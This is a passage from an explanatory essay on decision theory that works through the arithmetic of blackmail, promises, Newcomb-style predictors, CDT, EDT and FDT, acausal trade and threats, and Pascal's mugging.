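With a rescue worth 1,000,000 and a payment of 1,000, the limit on the driver's error rate is about 0.49975. In the original story she is wrong 1% of the time, so keeping promises is worth 989,010 and breaking them is worth 10,000. Keeping promises is better as long as she is right more than 50.025% of the time, which is barely more accurate than a coin toss. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is better only if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The driver's margin over 50% is half as large because the hitchhiker pays only if it gets the lift, while someone who takes one box gives up the $1,000 whether or not the million is there.

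The limit is lower when the promised payment is nearly as large as the benefit. In the loan game from the first section, the borrower turns 100 into 150 and owes 120, so b is 150 and k is 120. Keeping the promise is better only if the lender misjudges borrowers less than 1/6 of the time. Above that rate, the borrower does better on average by taking whatever loans she can get and not repaying them.

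Which policy is better depends on whether the driver helps people who would pay more often than people who wouldn't. Her two kinds of mistake don't have to be equally common. If she picks up half of the honest hitchhikers and 49.9% of the dishonest ones, honesty is still slightly better, because the payment is only a thousandth of what a rescue is worth.

### Why threats need much better predictors than promises do

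Both cases involve a payment of 1,000 and a possible loss of 1,000,000. But an error rate of 1% is far too high for refusing threats and makes almost no difference to keeping promises, because the two policies risk different amounts.

Suppose each of the other parties either responds perfectly to the agent's policy or doesn't respond to it at all. An unresponsive blackmailer threatens everyone, and an unresponsive driver gives everyone a lift. The table shows how much the agent gains or loses by having a policy of refusing threats rather than paying, or of keeping promises rather than breaking them.

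| | Other party responds to the policy | Other party doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing threats | gains 1,000 | loses 999,000 |
| Keeping promises | gains 999,000 | loses 1,000 |

An agent that refuses threats saves a small payment whenever its policy deters a blackmailer, but is worse off by nearly the full harm whenever it doesn't. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if responsive blackmailers outnumber unresponsive ones by more than 999 to 1. An agent that keeps its promises gains a rescue whenever its policy persuades a driver to help, and wastes only a small payment when the driver would have helped anyway. Keeping promises is therefore the better policy unless unresponsive drivers outnumber responsive ones by more than 999 to 1. Drivers who help nobody don't affect the comparison, since an agent they leave behind has nothing to pay for.

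An agent that makes its own threats also risks having them ignored. In LessWrong's example, Alice says that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. He steals something small anyway. Under CDT she would let it go, because revenge would now only add to her losses. Judged by the prior, however, being someone who takes revenge may be worthwhile if it deters enough thieves. Suppose that she loses 10 from a theft and another 40 from taking revenge, and that everybody would steal from her if she never retaliated. Without the policy, she loses 10 per potential thief. With it, she loses 50 for each one it fails to deter, so the policy is better only if it deters more than four in five of them.

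### When the agent cannot tell threats from promises

So far the agent has known whether it was dealing with a blackmailer or someone who had helped it. Suppose instead that it gets a message reading "Send me 1,000 by tonight." The sender may be a driver who rescued the agent from the desert after it promised to pay her. It was too feverish at the time to remember any of this. Or she may be a blackmailer whose program will ruin the agent if it doesn't pay. The message is the same either way, so any policy has to treat the two cases alike.

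Let p be the proportion of encounters that involve a promise, and suppose again that everyone predicts perfectly. An agent that would refuse never gets the message, since the driver leaves it in the desert and the blackmailer leaves it alone, so its policy is worth 0. An agent that would pay gains b − k from each driver and loses c to each blackmailer. Paying is better when

p(b − k) > (1 − p)c

or

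p > c / (b − k + c)

With the numbers used here, the right-hand side is exactly 1/1,000. If more than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's encounters involve a promise, it should pay everyone who asks, even though almost all of them may be blackmailers who would have left it alone if they had known it would refuse. With 1% promises and 99% threats, paying everyone gains an average of 9,990 per encounter from the drivers and loses an average of 990 to the blackmailers.

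The agent would do better still if it could tell blackmailers from drivers, refusing the first and paying the second. This is worth (1 − p) × 1,000 per encounter to an agent that would otherwise pay everyone, and p × 999,000 to one that would otherwise refuse everyone. For an agent that would otherwise choose the better of those two policies, it is worth at most 999, when p is 1/1,000. Checking who is asking is often worthwhile if it costs much less than the payment.

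### Each policy is best under some prior

The agent can now tell threats from promises again, and it meets blackmailers and drivers equally often. The table gives the value of the four policies under four priors. In two of them, 1 in 10,000 blackmailers is unresponsive, and in the other two, 1 in 100 is. The drivers either help only people who will pay or help everyone. Apart from this, nobody makes mistakes. The best value in each column is in bold.

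| Policy | 1 in 10,000 unresponsive, drivers help only payers | 1 in 100 unresponsive, drivers help only payers | 1 in 10,000 unresponsive, drivers help everyone | 1 in 100 unresponsive, drivers help everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse threats, keep promises | **499,450** | 494,500 | 499,450 | 494,500 |
| Pay threats, keep promises | 499,000 | **499,000** | 499,000 | 499,000 |
| Refuse threats, break promises | −50 | −5,000 | **499,950** | 495,000 |
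| Pay threats, break promises | −500 | −500 | 499,500 | **499,500** |

Each of the four policies is best under one of these priors. "Never give in" becomes bad advice when the share of unresponsive blackmailers rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. "Always pay" is best only in the second column. CDT and EDT agents end up paying threats and breaking promises, which is the best policy for an agent that mostly meets people who ignore what it would do.

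A mistake about promises can do far more damage than a mistake about threats, though. An agent that breaks its promises loses an average of 499,500 per encounter if the drivers help only people who will pay, while one that keeps them loses only 500 if the drivers help everyone. An agent that doesn't know which kind of driver it will meet should therefore keep its promises unless it is almost certain that they help everyone. Its policy on threats depends much more on whether the share of unresponsive blackmailers is nearer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, which most people would find hard to judge.

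## How does acausal dependence enter the calculation?

Whether an agent should refuse blackmailers depends on two probabilities. Let t₁ be the chance that someone threatens the agent if its policy is to pay, and t₀ the chance if its policy is to refuse. A payer loses c whenever a threat comes and a refuser loses H, so refusing is the better policy when

t₀ × H < t₁ × c

The condition in the last section was the case where t₁ is 1.

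In the threat game from the first section, c is 10 and H is 50. If 60% of payers receive a threat, refusing is better when fewer than 12% of refusers receive one. If 60% of refusers are threatened too, they lose 30 on average, while payers lose 6. Paying is better whenever payers and refusers are threatened at the same rate above zero, because c is smaller than H. A refuser does better only if its policy makes threats rare enough.

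Promises work in a similar way. If h₁ is the chance that a driver helps someone who would pay her and h₀ is the chance that she helps someone who wouldn't, keeping promises is better when h₁ × (b − k) > h₀ × b. If the two chances are equal, breaking promises is always better, because it saves k. An agent that is already holding the letter or standing in the city counts both chances as 1. This is why CDT and EDT agents pay the blackmailer but not the driver.

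Two agents can agree about how a blackmailer makes his forecasts and how often he is wrong, but still disagree about the gap between t₁ and t₀. To compare the two policies, an agent has to imagine having a policy it may not have, and decision theories differ over what else should change in the imagined case.

### What each account allows to vary

On the causal account, choosing a different policy changes only what the policy causes. If the agent adopts a policy of refusing before the blackmailer studies it, the policy helps cause his forecast, so t₀ can be lower than t₁. If it adopts the policy afterwards, the forecast does not change and the two chances are equal.

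On the evidential account, t₁ is the probability of a threat conditional on a policy of paying, and t₀ is the probability conditional on a policy of refusing. The policy can come after the forecast and still be evidence about it, as long as the agent doesn't yet know the forecast.

However, conditioning picks up every kind of correlation, including some that seem irrelevant to the choice. The usual example is the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them cancer, compared with 1% of people without the lesion. The agent doesn't know whether it has the lesion, and values smoking at 1,000 and avoiding cancer at 1,000,000. A CDT agent smokes, but on the standard analysis an EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion.

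Yudkowsky and Soares regard this example as badly confused, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. They still use it to show how lesions differ from predictors. A CDT agent would bind itself in advance to take one box in Newcomb's problem, since this would change the prediction, but it would see no point in binding itself not to smoke, since this would not affect the lesion.

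Subjunctive dependence is their name for the relation that holds with the predictor but not with the lesion. It also holds between two calculators doing the same sum, even if one is in Paris and the other in Tokyo. A fault in one calculator would weaken the link without removing it, because one display would still be good evidence about the other. But if both calculators happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

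Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else. Barnett turns these examples into a definition, on which B subjunctively depends on A if any of the following holds:

- A and B are physical events, and B causally depends on A.
- A states what the agent's decision function returns for some input, and B follows from A logically.
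- A states what the agent's decision function returns for some input, and B is the agent's resulting behaviour.

On this definition, a blackmailer's forecast depends on the same function as the agent's choice if he predicts by working through the agent's reasoning. It apparently doesn't if he only looks up the agent's age and income in a table, even if the table is just as accurate. An agent following EDT would care only about whether its choice was evidence about the forecast beyond what it could already infer from its age and income.

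### A blackmailer who studied a copy

The causal account differs from the other two when the blackmailer has studied something the agent can no longer affect. In Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case, this was a copy of the trading agent's original code. Suppose the researcher tests whether the copy would pay the $100 million he demands, and releases the virus if it would. The agent has to choose a policy before it knows whether he has released the virus. Apart from random slips, it reasons as the copy does, so the two make the same choice 95% of the time.

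| Account | t₁ | t₀ | Expected loss from paying ($ million) | Expected loss from refusing ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | s | s | 100s | 150s |
| Evidential | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95 | 7.5 |
| Subjunctive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95 | 7.5 |

Here s is the probability the agent assigns to the copy paying. On the causal account, s is the same whatever the agent chooses, so paying looks better unless s is zero. On the other two accounts, if the agent's policy is to refuse, the copy probably refuses too.

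A causal decision theorist may have an answer if the researcher tests the copy by running it. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that nobody could predict human choices almost perfectly without simulating people's thoughts. If a simulated person would be conscious, someone facing Newcomb's boxes can't tell whether they are the real participant or the simulated one. The simulated participant's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so Neal concludes that CDT recommends taking one box in this case.

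The same reasoning gives a mixed result for blackmail. Suppose that an agent reading a demand thinks it equally likely that it is the real agent or a simulation, and that a simulation would care about the real agent's money. Suppose also that it expects to pay. In the simulation, refusing would keep the blackmailer away and save c. In reality, it would turn a loss of c into a loss of H. Refusing is better if c is more than half of H, as it is for the trading agent. In mechanical blackmail, c is far less than half of H, so an agent that expects to pay should pay. But an agent that expects to refuse should refuse, because a perfect blackmailer would never send it a real letter, so any letter it reads must be in the simulation. CDT therefore allows either answer, depending on what the agent expects to do. The argument also gives no reason to refuse a blackmailer who forecasts from notes, or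 who reads the code without running it.

### How functional decision theory treats the letter

Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision function wherever anyone computes or models that function. Yudkowsky and Soares define it by analogy with a version of CDT that uses the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In such a graph, arrows run from causes to effects. The operation do(X = x) sets the variable X to the value x, recalculates everything downstream of X, and leaves the rest alone. The two theories then choose the act a that maximises these quantities:

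CDT: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the agent's utility, x is what it has observed, P is its probabilities, and G is the graph. CDT changes the variable for the agent's physical act. FDT changes the variable for the decision function's output given P, G and x, and the act is only one of the things that depend on that output.

The theories also handle observations differently. After seeing x, a CDT agent conditions on x, while an FDT agent changes the variable for its output on x rather than for its output on some other observation.

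FDT appears inside its own formula without making it circular, because the agent only needs a variable that stands for the output and doesn't have to know the output's value beforehand. In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem showing that a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

In mechanical blackmail, the relevant part of the graph looks like this:

```
output for "letter" ───┬──► forecast ──► letter sent or not ──┐
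                       └──────────────────────────────────────┼──► act
output for "no letter" ───────────────────────────────────────┘
```

The blackmailer forecasts what the function returns for "letter", and her forecast determines which of the two outputs the agent will act on. An agent that has received the letter does the following calculation:

1. Set the output for "letter" to "pay". The forecast becomes "pay", the blackmailer starts her program, and the agent pays. It loses 1,000.
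2. Set the output for "letter" to "refuse". The forecast becomes "refuse", the blackmailer leaves her program off, and no letter comes. The agent loses nothing.
3. Return "refuse", since losing nothing is better than losing 1,000.

In effect, the calculation uses t₁ = 1 and t₀ = 0, even though the agent has already received a letter. A CDT agent using the same graph would change only the act and hold the forecast and the letter fixed, so it pays.

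Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it is odd to hold a letter and reason about a world in which nobody sent it. But they argue that the CDT agent's reasoning is no less odd, because when the agent imagines refusing, it imagines that a perfect predictor has made a mistake.

### Where the map of dependence comes from

The calculation is easy once someone has drawn the graph, but FDT includes no method for drawing it. Pearl worked out how to infer the arrows of a causal graph from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares had no comparable method for logical dependence, and they called finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

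A function's output for a given input is logically necessary. If the agent's function returns "refuse", then its returning "pay" is as impossible as 6288 and 1048 adding up to 3159. This makes it difficult for the agent to compare its options, because it has to work out what would follow from something that couldn't be true. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible premises counterpossibles, and writers on decision theory often call them logical counterfactuals.

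Barnett thinks this rules FDT out as an ideal theory, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the agent's function returns a, and the agent considers what would happen if it returned b. From that contradiction, the agent could prove that b leads to any outcome, including one much better than a's, so FDT would recommend b. Barnett suggests that the agent should instead imagine having a different decision procedure, a supposition that is false but not impossible.

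Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal and thought it only moved the problem. Newcomb's predictor forecasts what the agent's actual function will return, so an agent that imagines having a different function gets the right answer only if it also imagines that the forecast changes to match. It still needs to know what else in the world would change along with its function. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people seem to manage this kind of reasoning in practice. Mathematicians discuss what would be true if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. People can also often tell when someone is trying to predict them, and think about how their choices bear on the prediction.

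Soares and Fallenstein examined two ways of making the idea precise. One was to draw a graph with a single node for the agent's algorithm. This requires a way to find the algorithm wherever it occurs, even if someone has rewritten it in another programming language or disguised it. The method must also handle partial resemblance, which a search for exact copies would miss. If an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the graph should show that the opponent's act depends on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness.

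The other way was to search for proofs of the form "if the agent's algorithm returns this policy, this outcome results". The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy it can prove would lead to the outcome it is considering. In a simplified retro blackmail case, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. No proof exists that paying leads to losing nothing, but the procedure can prove that refusing does, because the copy in the researcher's hands would refuse as well. It therefore refuses, without anyone having to tell it where the copy is.

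This procedure depends on whether a proof exists, which no ordinary program can always determine, and it can't weigh probabilities. It can also go wrong when assessing other programs. Suppose a program always returns "low", and the options high, medium and low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Since the program provably never returns "medium", the statement "if it returns medium, the result is 3" counts as true, so the procedure may name medium as the best option. The procedure avoids this mistake when it assesses itself. If it proved that it wouldn't choose some policy, it could also prove that the policy led to the best outcome, so it would choose it.

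*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) found that nobody could yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what it needs to know. An EDT agent can observe what happens to similar agents that make different choices, and a CDT agent can learn from an experiment that assigns acts at random. An FDT agent would need to know what happens when a function returns a different output everywhere at once, and no one knows how to test that by experiment.

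They suggested using an updateless version of EDT, which conditions on the agent's decision rule and ignores what the agent has since observed. Such an agent could learn from how others with different rules have fared. They think this version is probably an adequate substitute for FDT and differs from it only in problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

For blackmail, this would mean estimating t₁ and t₀ from how often payers and refusers receive threats. But if refusers tend to be poor and blackmailers threaten only the rich, the records will show few threats against refusers even if no blackmailer considers whether his target would refuse. A rich agent should therefore compare itself only with other rich agents, and it may also have to allow for other differences that it doesn't know about.

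### Separating updatelessness from dependence

An agent that refuses blackmailers may differ from a CDT agent by being updateless, by recognising acausal dependence, or in both ways. Two cases show what each contributes.

The first is XOR blackmail. An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it 1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay if it received a letter asking for 1,000. She sends the letter only if there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent won't pay. The letter explains all this. Despite its name, XOR blackmail involves no threat in Schelling's sense, because the predictor never proposes to do harm.

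An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because it reasons that if it pays, there must be no termites and it loses only 1,000, whereas if it refuses, there must be termites and it loses 1,000,000. Some defenders of EDT argue that an agent which knows its own inclinations well enough will stop treating its choice as evidence about the world, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in this case the agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly.

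Now compare the two policies before any letter arrives. Let p be the probability of termites and assume that the forecast is perfect.

| Policy | Termites (p) | No termites (1 − p) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses 1,000,000 | Letter, loses 1,000 | 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) |
| Refuse | Letter, loses 1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | 1,000,000p |

The paying policy costs 1,000(1 − p) more. The probability of termites is p under both policies, so the money only buys letters that contain good news. Soares and Fallenstein gave an earlier version in which a researcher asks the trading agent for $100 million, and there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A policy of refusing loses $0.6 million on average, and a policy of paying loses $100.2 million.

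An EDT agent that chooses its policy in advance refuses to pay, even though it still relies on evidence. A CDT agent refuses without being updateless, because paying doesn't affect the termites.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each has to cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
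|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The figures are the agent's payoffs, and the twin's are symmetric. A CDT agent treats the twin's choice as fixed and defects, because defecting gets it 1,000 more whatever the twin chooses. The twin does the same, so each gets 1,000. EDT and FDT agents cooperate and get 1,000,000 each.

Being updateless makes no difference here, because neither player observes anything before choosing. The agent's policy is just its act, and a CDT agent that chose policies would still defect. Whether the agent cooperates depends on whether it treats the twin's choice as varying with its own. The twin doesn't have to be exact for cooperating to be better. If the two make the same choice with probability m, cooperating is worth 1,000,000m and defecting is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000m, so cooperating is better when m is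 above 0.5005. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem becomes better at the same level of predictor accuracy, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same.

The link between the twins holds only while both choices come from the same reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein note that if a programmer could change one twin's code after the copying, the programmer should make that twin defect, since the change wouldn't affect the other. They think an agent deciding for itself is in a different position, because its twin is working through the same decision.

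MacDermott and colleagues put this split into a single framework. In their graphs, each variable has a second variable that determines how it responds to its causes. For the agent's decision, this second variable is its decision rule. A theory is updateless if it evaluates decision rules and doesn't condition on what the agent has observed. It needs both changes, because an agent that evaluates whole rules but still conditions on its observations will usually act just as before. Separately, a theory may be evidential, causal or functional, depending on whether it conditions on the choice, changes it in a physical causal model, or changes it in a model that includes logical dependence. This makes six theories, which behave as follows in three problems:

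| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT that updates | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The middle column depends only on whether the theory is updateless, and the last column depends only on the kind of dependence the theory recognises. Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor examined the agent's decision rule, so changing the rule changes the prediction.

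Mechanical blackmail resembles Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, since the letter reveals the blackmailer's forecast. If the blackmailer examined the agent itself, the agent refuses to pay whether it follows updateless CDT, updateless EDT or FDT. If she examined a copy that the agent can't affect, an agent that follows updateless CDT pays, while one that follows updateless EDT or FDT still refuses.

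### Agents who never communicate

If a choice can depend on another agent's reasoning without any causal contact, two agents might trade with or threaten each other without exchanging a message. In an acausal trade, each agent does something the other wants because it expects the other to do the same in return. In an acausal threat, one agent would harm something the other values unless the other complies, and the target learns of this only by working out what such an agent would do.

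For a trade, let g be what helping costs the agent and v what the other party's help is worth to it. Let r₁ be the chance that the other party helps if the agent's policy is to help, and r₀ the chance if it isn't. Helping is better when

(r₁ − r₀) × v > g

If an agent gives up 20 by helping and the other's help is worth 100, the gap has to be more than 0.2. In the twin prisoner's dilemma it only has to be more than 0.001. A gap could exist because the two agents reason alike, as the twins do, or because each can model the other and helps only those that would help in return. In either case, each agent has to know roughly what the other wants and be able to provide it. If there are many possible partners, a tiny gap for each may be enough, because the agent gives up g only once and the expected benefits add up.

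An acausal threat also requires the target to work out that the threatener exists and what it wants. The threatener has to tell from a model of the target whether the target complied. If it didn't, the threatener has to do the harm, even though doing so leaves the threatener worse off and the target may never find out.

The sum also changes because there is no letter. A victim of ordinary blackmail pays only when a demand arrives, but an agent that gives in to imagined demands pays c whether or not anyone is making them. Let d₀ be the chance of suffering the harm if it ignores such threats and d₁ the chance if it complies. Ignoring them is better when

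(d₀ − d₁) × H < c

With a demand of 10 and a harm of 50, complying makes sense only if it lowers the chance of harm by more than 1/5. Suppose there is an even chance of each of three things: a capable threatener exists, it can model the agent well enough, and it would carry out a threat it had expected to fail. If these chances are independent, d₀ is 1/8, which is less than 1/5, so the agent should ignore the threat.

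The best argument for ignoring such threats concerns the last of those chances. A threatener that can tell from a model whether the agent complied can usually tell from the same model whether it would comply. If it predicts that the agent ignores such threats, it would gain nothing by making one and lose something by carrying it out. An acausal threatener has to be a good predictor, unlike an ordinary blackmailer, who can send letters without knowing anything about his targets. This suggests that most acausal threateners would be responsive and would leave an agent that ignored them alone. A policy of complying would give every such party a reason to make demands, and the agent would lose c many times.

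Some threateners might still be unresponsive, for example because they committed to their threats before looking at what their targets would do. If the harm is a thousand times as bad as meeting the demand, complying is better if it lowers the chance of harm by more than 1 in 1,000, and it is hard to be confident that it doesn't. But an agent that has received no message also has little reason to think that complying helps. Another unseen party might want the opposite and punish those who comply, which would raise d₁. Unless the agent has evidence that one demand is more likely than its opposite, the chance of being punished for refusing and the chance of being punished for complying may roughly cancel.

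It is also uncertain how much dependence there is between agents that aren't copies. The calculators are linked because they compute exactly the same function, but nobody has a precise account of how far this extends to two people, or a person and some distant creature, who reason in roughly similar ways. An agent that updates on what it learns may also lose the link over time, because its choice is no longer evidence about what the other party did once it knows the answer.

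People who agree on the facts can still disagree about acausal dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten agents who can each pay 1,000 to vote, and who each receive 1,000,000 if all ten do. In their view, FDT agents who know that they reason alike will all vote. A CDT agent votes only if it expects the others to. If it treats their choices as independent, it must think each of them at least 46% likely to vote. Neal rejects the idea that similar reasoning gives people a reason to cooperate. He argues that a self-interested person should defect in a prisoner's dilemma and stay at home in a large election. He also describes how a predictor could use statistical patterns to forecast choices in Newcomb's problem well enough for EDT to recommend taking one box, but maintains that taking both would still be rational.

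The case for strong dependence is clearest where exact copies exist. MacDermott and colleagues observe that people rarely meet copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors, whereas others can duplicate an AI system or inspect its code. In most human dealings, the gap between t₁ and t₀ probably comes more from reputation and what people can observe of each other's character, which are ordinary causal links.

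## Does maximising expected value pick out one algorithm?

V(D) is the sum of what a procedure D gets in each environment, weighted by the prior. In examples with a handful of environments and policies, some policy always has the highest value. With infinitely many environments, there may be no highest value, or V(D) may be undefined. Where a maximum exists, many different algorithms usually reach it.

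### When the sum has no value

Suppose that one of infinitely many strangers will approach the agent and demand 1. The probability that it is stranger n is 1/2ⁿ, and stranger n will do harm worth 2ⁿ if the agent refuses. An agent that pays everyone loses 1, whoever comes. For an agent that refuses everyone, each stranger contributes 1/2ⁿ × −2ⁿ, or −1, so

V(refuse everyone) = −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 − …

The expected value of refusing everyone is minus infinity, and paying everyone is clearly better. But expected value can't rank some other pairs of policies. An agent that pays only the odd-numbered strangers also has an expected value of minus infinity. Whenever an odd-numbered stranger comes, it does better than the agent that refuses everyone, and it never does worse.

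Now suppose that the even-numbered strangers only want to test the agent's nerve, and will give it 2ⁿ if it refuses. The series becomes

V(refuse everyone) = −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − …

The running total alternates between −1 and 0, and nothing about the situation fixes the order of the terms. The total rises without limit if we add two rewards for every harm, and falls without limit if we add two harms for every reward. Refusing everyone therefore has no expected value, not even an infinite one, so we can't compare it with paying.

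Vast but finite stakes cause trouble even when the expected value is well defined. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turned it into a story. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a magical reward the next day. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, and he thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, so Pascal would give up the equivalent of one happy day for an expected gain of 100. He can find no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

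Bostrom's mugger makes a promise, but in another version he threatens to simulate people and torture them. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* claims that this version is easy to deal with, because the agent can commit itself to ignoring all blackmail, while the promise remains a problem. But this commitment does better than paying only if it deters enough muggers. Suppose the mugger threatens harm worth 1,000 quadrillion days, and there is again a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he can and will carry it out. Each time a mugger approaches, an agent that refuses loses the equivalent of 100 days on average, and an agent that pays loses the equivalent of 1 day. Refusing is then better only if it keeps away more than 99% of the muggers. If they threaten a million times as much harm and are just as likely to carry it out, it has to keep away all but 1 in 100 million. However well a policy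 of refusal deters muggers, some larger threat would make paying look better, unless larger threats are less likely to be real.

### Ways to repair the sum

One repair is to put a limit on utility. If every outcome's utility lies between −B and B, so does V(D), because the probabilities add up to 1. With a limit of a million happy days, the mugger's offer is worth at most a ten-billionth of a day to Pascal, so he keeps his wallet. But an agent with such a limit hardly cares about anything beyond it. If harm to a million people is already close to the limit, harm to a billion people counts as barely worse. The limit also has to be low enough, because Pascal would still pay if it were 1,000 quadrillion days.

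Another repair is to assign lower probabilities to larger promises and threats. Bostrom's Pascal does this at first. He thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would bring him 100 livres, but a much smaller chance of 20,000. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. The repair works only if the probability falls faster than the stakes rise. If the chance that someone keeps a promise worth u is 1/u², the promise has an expected value of 1/u, so bigger promises are worth less. If the chance is 1/u, every promise has an expected value of 1, as happened with the strangers.

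The mugger gets around this by claiming magic powers. Someone with such powers could give Pascal a large number of happy days as easily as a small one, so it is unclear why the probability should keep falling as the promise grows. A prior that favours worlds with short descriptions doesn't help much, because a few symbols can describe an enormous number. The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability of any hypothesis on which the agent is in a rare position to affect vast numbers of people who can't affect the agent in the same way. This helps with threats to simulate and torture many people, but not with a promise to extend Pascal's own life.

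An agent could also ignore probabilities below some threshold, but the result would depend on how finely it divides the environments. Suppose it ignores anything less likely than 1 in a million. If there are a million threats, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, it will ignore all of them, even though there is a 10% chance that one of them is real.

Pascal might instead reason that some other stranger could reward him just as much for keeping his wallet. The last section used a similar argument against giving in to imagined threats. The argument may work for a single offer, but it is weaker in the case of the strangers, where the rewards match the harms and the sum still has no value. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility, and considers how far this would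 protect him from later muggers.

These repairs don't all lead to the same policy, so an agent has to choose one before it can say which policy is best.

Even if every policy has a finite value, there may be no best one. Suppose a threatener will go away for any payment greater than zero. Whatever the agent plans to pay, it would do better to pay half as much. Real money has a smallest coin, so there is a smallest payment that works, and the problem doesn't arise. In general, if there are finitely many policies and each has a finite value, at least one has the highest value.

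### Why different algorithms tie

In a fair problem, outcomes depend on what the agent does or would do, not on the procedure it uses to decide. If D is a procedure and π is the policy it produces, then U(D, e) = U(π, e) in every fair environment e. So V(D) = V(π), and all procedures that produce the same policy have the same value.

The shopkeeper from the first section estimates the consequences of each reply, while her brother follows their father's card. If their replies always match, they therefore do equally well. An updateless agent may search more than a billion policies to find the right replies to 30 kinds of letter, but a 30-row table of those replies does just as well.

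V(D) measures only what a procedure gets, so the work of deciding what to write in the table doesn't affect the table's value. The value would be the same if someone had filled in the table by tossing coins and happened to get every row right.

If thinking takes time or money, the table does better than the search. But outcomes then depend on how the agent decides, so the problem isn't strictly fair. This kind of unfairness is very common, and it favours procedures that use less time or money over clever ones that would give the same answers.

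A CDT agent that commits itself early enough can often get the same results as an updateless agent. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* uses this to argue against the claim that agents who follow rival theories will end up with more resources.

The same essay criticises a 2014 thesis by Daniel Hintze, which argued that updateless decision theory succeeds more than its rivals. Hintze defined success as having the highest expected utility in advance, and an updateless agent chooses its policy by that measure, so the conclusion follows trivially. The earlier argument that policy selection can't do worse when judged by the prior is trivial in the same way. It is valid, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks agents should be judged differently.

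There may also be several best policies. If nobody would ever send the shopkeeper a letter in Latin or care what she would do with one, policies that differ only in how she would answer it are equally good. Other policies can happen to have the same expected value under a particular prior.

### When others reward the procedure itself

Algorithms with the same policy can have different expected values if someone rewards or punishes agents for how they decide. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose capacity for rational thought is above a certain level. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", in which an agent chooses the option that comes first in the alphabet. This is usually a terrible rule, but it does very well if a predictor rewards the people who follow it and punishes everyone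 else.

Suppose the shopkeeper and her brother, whose replies to every letter match, might meet one of two mind readers. The first pays 100 to people who work out their replies, and the second pays 300 to people who follow a card. The probability of meeting the first is p.

| Procedure | Mind reader who rewards working it out (p) | Mind reader who rewards following a card (1 − p) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
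| Works out each reply | 100 | 0 | 100p |
| Follows the card | 0 | 300 | 300(1 − p) |

The procedures tie when p is 3/4. If p is 0.8, working it out is worth 80 and following the card is worth 60. If p is 0.7, the values are 70 and 90. The ranking reverses even though each procedure still responds to every letter as it did before.

We can do the same for any procedure. For each one, a mind reader could fine everybody who uses it and nobody else, so no procedure is best in every environment. A mind reader could also reward only that procedure's users, and a prior that makes this environment likely enough can put almost any procedure first, including the alphabetical one. Without some restriction on environments or on the prior, maximising expected value doesn't favour any particular algorithm.

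### Can fairness rule these cases out?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does better than all others in every setting. They argue that being punished for using a theory is no evidence that the theory is bad at making decisions. They therefore compare theories only on fair problems, which they describe informally as those where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They hope that one general-purpose theory will match or beat its rivals on all fair problems, and they think it may be FDT because they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

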